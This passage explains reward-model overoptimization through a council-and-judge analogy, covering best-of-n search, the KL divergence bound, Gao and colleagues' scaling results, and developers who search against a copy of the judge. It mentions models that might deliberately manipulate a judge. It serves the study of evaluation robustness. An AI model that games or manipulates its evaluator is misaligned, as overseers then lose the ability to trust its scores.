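Even a well-supported forecast applies only to the kind of search it was based on. Jones and colleagues assumed that the queries in testing and in later use came from the same source, and they note that real attackers may adapt. A program that rewrites its best drafts, or a new model that better predicts the judge's ratings, will produce different towns from those in the original sample, so the council's straight line could be useless for the new program even if it was accurate for the old one.

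KL divergence doesn't solve this, because it measures distance from what a particular program ordinarily writes. The best of a million drafts is at most 12.8 nats away whether the writer is a clumsy program or the most capable model in the world, though the towns could be completely different.

A little evidence suggests that a stronger writer need not make things worse. When Gao and colleagues replaced a writer of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, true quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the judge's score and true quality was nearly the same. But they tried only two sizes, and neither model could deliberately manipulate a judge. They warn that their curves may not hold once models can, and current models are far more capable than those they tested.

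The council can avoid some of this extrapolation by searching less than it did in testing. If the judge has withstood a million drafts from the current program, the council could let the same program write only 1,000, and test again before switching to a better program. It has much less control over how much others search. A property developer who submits a single plan may have tried a million versions on a copy of the judge first, and the council would see only the version that scored best. Unless the council can keep developers from getting a copy, it should test the judge against the strongest search a developer could run.
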